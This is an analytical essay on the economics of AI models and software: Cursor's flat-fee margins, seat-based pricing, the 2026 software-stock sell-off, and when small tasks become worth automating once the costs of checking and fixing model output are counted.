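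### When flat fees met growing token use

Oninvest reports that Cursor's individual plans cost $20 and $200 a month. A flat fee carries little risk while customers ask for short completions, but agents use far more tokens. Willison's busy day of coding, described earlier, came to about $83 at Fable 5's list prices, more than four months of the cheaper plan. The same tokens would cost about $13 at Composer 2.5's prices, but 21 such days in a month would still cost $266, more than the $200 plan brings in. Companies can still charge flat fees because most subscribers use much less than this.

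In mid-2025, Cursor replaced the 500 fast requests a month in its $20 plan with about $20 of usage, counted at the model makers' prices. After some customers faced unexpected charges, Cursor apologised and offered refunds.

The margins were still thin a year later. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* estimates Cursor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, at about −20%. At that margin, Cursor spends $1.20 on direct costs for every dollar of sales. A directory page from Komo says the company reached a slightly positive margin in 2026, losing money on individual subscribers and making money on businesses. Both are outsiders' estimates and may refer to different months.

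Cursor had a clear financial reason to want its own model. If a subscriber pays $20 and uses $24 of other companies' tokens, Cursor's margin is −20%. Moving half of that use to a model that costs a tenth as much cuts the cost to $13.20 and raises the margin to 34%. Cursor couldn't simply raise its prices, because Anthropic and OpenAI sold cheap flat-rate plans for their own coding tools and paid only their own serving costs on them.

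Software priced per user, or seat, has the opposite problem, because a good agent reduces the number of users. Suppose a firm has 100 service staff who each handle 500 conversations a month, and it pays $100 a month per seat, or $10,000 in total. If an agent resolves 67% of the 50,000 conversations, the firm needs about 33 seats, and the vendor's seat revenue falls to $3,300. At $0.99 per resolution, the agent would bring in about $33,000. The vendor therefore gains if it sells the agent, but loses two thirds of its revenue from the firm if it sells only seats.

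### The fall in software shares

Investors drew a similar conclusion in early 2026. On one Tuesday in February, Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell 15.83%, its largest one-day drop on record, and LegalZoom fell 19.68%, according to KEYT. Forrester's *SaaS As We Know It Is Dead* (2026) puts the loss across software shares at over $1 trillion in seven days. (SaaS, short for software as a service, is software rented by subscription.) The S&P 500 software and services index lost more than 26% from late January to its low in April.

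The timing suggests that AI caused the sell-off, which sped up just after Anthropic released its plug-ins. Two of the companies hit hardest sell legal products, and investors at the time also named AI as the cause.

Software companies also had older problems. Struta (2026) notes that growth had never recovered from the end of the 2021–2022 boom, that layoffs at large customers were reducing the number of seats, and that share-based pay had more than doubled since 2019. An investor quoted there saw no real sign of companies replacing large vendors with tools they had built themselves. Tunguz (2026) found that shares in companies growing faster than 20% a year had risen in 2026, while shares in slower-growing ones had fallen. But slow growth was publicly known well before February, so it can better explain which shares fell than why they fell that week.

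The recovery is some evidence against the fear. Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, reports that by October the software index was up 5% for the year, and that analysts expected 2026 earnings to grow 20.6%, up from the 13.8% they expected in March. But by late November the index was slightly down for the year again. Share performance varied widely between companies, according to Herbert (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times article. Salesforce and Adobe were down more than 30% and Intuit 58%, while the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were up 72% and 89%.

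Strong earnings this year can't settle the question, because a share price covers profits far into the future. A standard formula values a company at:

value = yearly profit / (required return − growth rate)

With a required return of 10% and growth of 5%, the company is worth 20 times its profit. If investors cut their growth estimate to 3.2%, it is worth 14.7 times its profit, a fall of about 26%. A modest loss of confidence in long-run growth is therefore enough to cause a drop the size of the one in early 2026, even if the company hasn't yet lost any customers.

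Cheaper software might also enlarge the market. The Economist's *Why software stocks like Salesforce, Workday, SAP and ServiceNow are getting pummelled* finds that a 10% fall in software prices is associated with a 20% rise in American business spending on software. This figure covers the whole economy and does not show which sellers get the extra money.

### What still protects a seller

A seller's data protects it only if a general model can't do the same job without that data. Chegg owned a huge archive of answers, but models could produce their own. Intercom has records of which replies solved customers' problems, and nobody can collect that information from the public web. The records will also remain useful when Intercom changes its base model, which it says it plans to do over time.

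**Integration** means connecting to a customer's other systems with the right permissions. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that users typically buy an assembled system rather than raw tokens, and that publishing a model's weights does not release the tools around it. This advantage may weaken as agents get better at moving software from one system to another. Anthropic already says that Fable 5.2 helped its engineers finish migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

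Trust and liability matter most where mistakes are expensive. *The Customer Is the Builder* includes the expected cost of failure in the price of a home-made tool. For example, a home-made payroll tool that costs $2,000 a year and has a 2% yearly chance of a $300,000 error has an expected cost of $8,000 a year, more than a $6,000 subscription. The comparison holds only if the vendor's product fails less often or the vendor pays for the damage, and many software contracts cap what the vendor owes.

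**Distribution**, a seller's existing access to customers, is partly why Intercom and Cursor both agreed to sell themselves to larger companies. Intercom renamed itself Fin, and in June 2026 Salesforce agreed to buy it for $3.6 billion. The deal will let Fin deploy its technology "far and wide", according to The Irish Times' *Salesforce to buy Irish-founded tech firm Fin for $3.6bn* (2026). Cursor had many customers but needed computing power. In August, SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Cursor (2026) told customers to expect more capable models at lower cost, now that it can use its owner's chips.

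## Which small tasks become worth automating?

Software companies build tools for jobs that many customers share. Much of the work inside a firm is too small or too specific for that, and until recently people did it by hand because a custom AI system would have cost more than their time. General models remove most of the cost of building such a system, but they reduce the cost of checking its work by much less.

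### What a custom system had to earn

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines the older economics of computer vision, software that interprets images. It identifies, in a US government database of occupations, 420 tasks that consist mainly of looking at something, such as checking that a tray holds the right items. People who knew the jobs, about nine per task, said how accurate a worker has to be. The paper uses their answers to estimate the cost of building an equally accurate system and running it for five years, then compares that cost with the pay of the people doing the task.

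"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each. Checking ingredients for spoilage makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so automating it would save about $14,000 a year.

A custom system would cost far more. Svanberg and colleagues put the engineering at $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. They discount future amounts at 5% a year, which makes a yearly sum over five years worth about 4.55 times itself. Leaving out data and computing, the system pays for itself if:

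4.55 × (yearly pay for the task) > building cost + 4.55 × (yearly maintenance)

On these figures, the firm must spend at least $631,000 a year on the task for automation to break even, which is the cost of ingredient checks by about 220 bakers. This break-even size is called the minimum viable scale.

Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US non-farm businesses, and the tasks behind only 23% of that pay were worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

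The engineering cost figure comes from a single project, which made forecasts from data over time and didn't read images. This has a limited effect on the result, because cutting the engineering cost by 80% raises the 23% to no more than 33%. Each task's share of a job is also a rough estimate, because it's based on ratings of importance, not measured time.

### Cheaper systems and shared systems

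Svanberg and colleagues then asked what would make more tasks worth automating. The table gives the share of vision pay in each case.

| Scenario | Share worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system at the original cost | 23% |
| Data and computing are free, and a small team builds the system for $165,000 and maintains it for $122,840 a year | 49% |
| System costs fall 10% a year from 2022 | under half by 2042 |
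| System costs fall 50% a year from 2022 | half by 2026, but still not all by 2042 |
| One shared system does each task for the whole economy | 88% |

As AI gets cheaper, the share of tasks worth automating grows slowly because tasks differ so much in size. Some would justify a $100 million system and others wouldn't justify one costing $1,000, so each similar increase in the share requires another large proportional cut in cost. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, identifies the main expense as adapting a general system to one firm's job, which it calls the "last mile".

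A shared service divides that expense among many firms, but Svanberg and colleagues doubted that firms would adopt one quickly. Somebody has to sell it to each firm, firms may refuse to share their data, and a system that finds broken bones in x-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images. They also thought general models were unlikely to replace specialised ones entirely. One manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no general provider would have had the data to label those parts.

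That objection is weaker now that a firm can put its own catalogue in the prompt, although a general model may still fail to tell two similar brackets apart in a blurred photograph. The researchers expected language models to carry over between jobs more easily than vision models, but left measuring that effect to later work.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, includes the option of automating only part of a task. It finds that when each firm acts alone, about 11% of pay for vision tasks is worth automating, mostly through partial automation. The methods differ too much to compare this figure directly with the 23%. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so the cheapest arrangement is often for a system to handle the easy cases and a person to handle the rest.

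### A task worth $5,000 a year

Suppose a small wholesaler receives 4,000 orders a year by email, and a clerk paid $25 an hour takes three minutes to type each one into the stock system. The task costs $5,000 a year. Over five years, discounted as above, that comes to about $22,700, so a $100,000 system would lose money even if it cost nothing to run.

A general model needs only a prompt and a connection to the stock system. If each order takes 2,000 input and 500 output tokens, processing a year's orders costs $36 on Claude Sonnet 5.5. On Claude Fable 5.2, with 2,000 reasoning tokens per order, it costs $464.

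General models combine the two routes that Svanberg and colleagues considered, because customers share the cost of development and each adapts the model to its own task by writing instructions. Nobody has to design or sell a product for the wholesaler's particular kind of order.

### What firms have started to do

The most direct evidence on work that people used to leave undone comes from Anthropic, which sells the tool involved. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't otherwise have happened (Anthropic, 2025). Examples included documentation, tests, dashboards and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. A separate usage analysis found that 8.6% of tasks in the company's coding tool were small repairs that people normally put off.

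These are employees' own estimates, and the employees are among the world's heaviest AI users. The work is also worth less than it used to cost. If nobody would spend $2,000 of staff time on a dashboard, it is probably worth less than $2,000 to the firm.

Other companies also spread their use of AI thinly over many tasks. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations that had used OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT for six months. Writing, communication and summarising information were the most common uses, but planning, data analysis, legal work and finance were common too. One would expect this pattern if people were handing over many small tasks, but the data don't record how they did the work before. Among US public companies, OpenAI's customers were larger than average, so the smallest firms may not be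 the first to benefit.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used Ramp's payment records to track business spending on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr, where firms hire freelancers for small jobs. More than half of the businesses that used these sites in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Among the firms that had relied on freelancers most, each dollar drop in freelance spending came with three cents more spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Among the next most reliant firms, the increase was 30 cents.

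The three-cent figure is probably too low. The main results for that group, a 0.8-point rise in AI's share of spending against a 15-point fall in the freelancers' share, give about five cents. The method also counts only the AI spending beyond that of the firms least reliant on freelancers, so it leaves out any subscription that every firm buys. And Stevens couldn't see what the firms paid their own staff to set up and run the AI.

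Token prices don't seem to decide which tasks firms automate. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that businesses used Claude more for tasks that cost more. Computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks and were far more common. Because this compares different tasks, it doesn't show that a price cut would leave use for a given task unchanged. But it suggests that for most tasks the fee was already small next to the value of the work.

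### Model fees next to pay

The model's fee for a single piece of office work is usually tiny. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) examines how a research centre chooses which outside scientists may use its instruments. A human review costs about $54.90 per proposal, or $3,843 for 70 proposals. A model can rank the same 70 by comparing every pair, which takes 2,415 comparisons at 0.46 cents each, or about $11. That is 0.3% of the human cost, not counting any human check of the ranking.

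Unlike small tasks, agents that run all day can be expensive. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them*, quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that his team spends "far" more on computing than on employees. His team does AI research, so the comparison is probably a poor guide to the cost of handling a clerk's orders. Landymore also reports that some heavy users spend more than $150,000 a month.

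Model fees can also be a small part of the total cost. *Lumen*, a June 2026 paper unrelated to the translation model of the same name, describes software that carries out a systematic review, a study that combines all the research on a medical question. The median fee was $22.65, which excludes the time researchers spend defining the question, checking the output and interpreting the results. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) models nuclear licensing and estimates that the most novel questions require $400 of computing and $27,000 of remaining human work. In an example from *ACEM* (2026), a method for estimating the cost of AI-written software, model fees are 5.5% of the total and a ten-minute review by a developer is most of the rest. The licensing and software figures both rest on assumptions.

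### Measuring the cost of checking

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how long checking takes. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience contributed real tasks from 44 occupations, and other experts compared the models' work with the human versions without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks in the main comparison, an expert took an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361, while reviewing took 109 minutes, worth $86. GPT-5's fee was about 76 cents, or 1/474 of the expert's pay.

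Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated the cost of a workflow in which an expert reviews the model's attempt and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. GPT-5's work beat the human's 39% of the time, so the expected cost is:

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = about $307

Including the cost of checking and redoing the work shrinks the saving from 474-fold to 1.18-fold. Model fees are a quarter of one percent of the total cost, checking is 28%, and redoing the work is 72%. The table uses the same formula and changes one assumption at a time.

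| Case | Model fee | Checking | Redoing | Total | Saving on $361 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as measured | $0.76 | $86 | $220 | $307 | 15% |
| Free tokens | $0 | $86 | $220 | $306 | 15% |
| Expert redoes only bad or dangerous work | $0.76 | $86 | $64 | $151 | 58% |
| Model's work always good enough | $0.76 | $86 | $0 | $87 | 76% |

The third row is probably closer to real practice than the first. When experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated only about 29% of its results as bad or worse, and most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. The $86 may also be too high, because the reviewers were comparing at least two pieces of work and a manager would read only one. Work from newer models very likely needs less redoing than work from GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

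Errors that get past the reviewer could push the cost the other way, and the calculation leaves them out. About 3% of GPT-5's losing results were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, or roughly 1.8% of all tasks. If nobody caught them and each did $20,000 of damage, the average loss would be about $366 a task, more than the expert's pay for doing the job. (Human experts make such mistakes too, but the study didn't measure how often.)

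### When a small task can go unchecked

Checking becomes cheaper as models make fewer errors, even though it doesn't get cheaper with tokens. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a rule for when to stop. If it takes κ minutes on average to find an error, R minutes to fix it and c minutes to deal with one that gets through, checking is worthwhile only if the model's error rate is above

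κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, checking for an error takes 5 minutes, fixing one takes 10, and missing one wastes 600, so checking saves time only when the error rate is above about 0.85%. If a missed error wastes only 60 minutes, that threshold rises to 10%, and many more tasks can go unchecked.

The owner also has to know the error rate. Lijo calculates that somebody has to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. A weekly task would take nearly seven years to produce that many drafts. For the 10% threshold, 29 error-free drafts are enough, or about seven months of weekly work. A person will therefore have to check rare tasks with expensive errors for a long time, however cheap the model is.

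If connecting the model to the wholesaler's stock system takes a developer 40 hours at $50 an hour, it costs $2,000.

- If the clerk checks every order and each check takes one minute, checking costs $1,667 a year. The firm saves about $3,300 a year and recovers the $2,000 in just over seven months.
- If each check takes two and a half minutes, the firm saves only about $800 a year, and recovering the $2,000 takes two and a half years.
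- If nobody checks, the model gets 2% of the orders wrong, and each mistake takes 30 minutes to sort out, the mistakes cost $1,000 a year. The firm saves nearly $4,000.

Free tokens would add $36 a year in each case.

More than half of Anthropic's engineers said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work. One found Claude excellent wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Another wouldn't use it for a task of under ten minutes because explaining the task takes too long. But a short task that comes up 4,000 times a year needs explaining only once, so it can be worth automating when a longer one-off task isn't.

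The cost of connecting systems may fall faster than the cost of checking, because models can do some of the connecting themselves. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026), a model matched and merged records from different sources. Setting up each of three standard test cases took about 1.9 hours and $9, compared with at least 19 hours of a person's time, and the results were of similar quality. An undocumented, twenty-year-old stock system would probably take longer.

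Some small tasks will stay manual even if the software costs nothing. A baker who opens a bag of flour can see at once whether it has spoiled, and photographing it for a model would take longer than looking.
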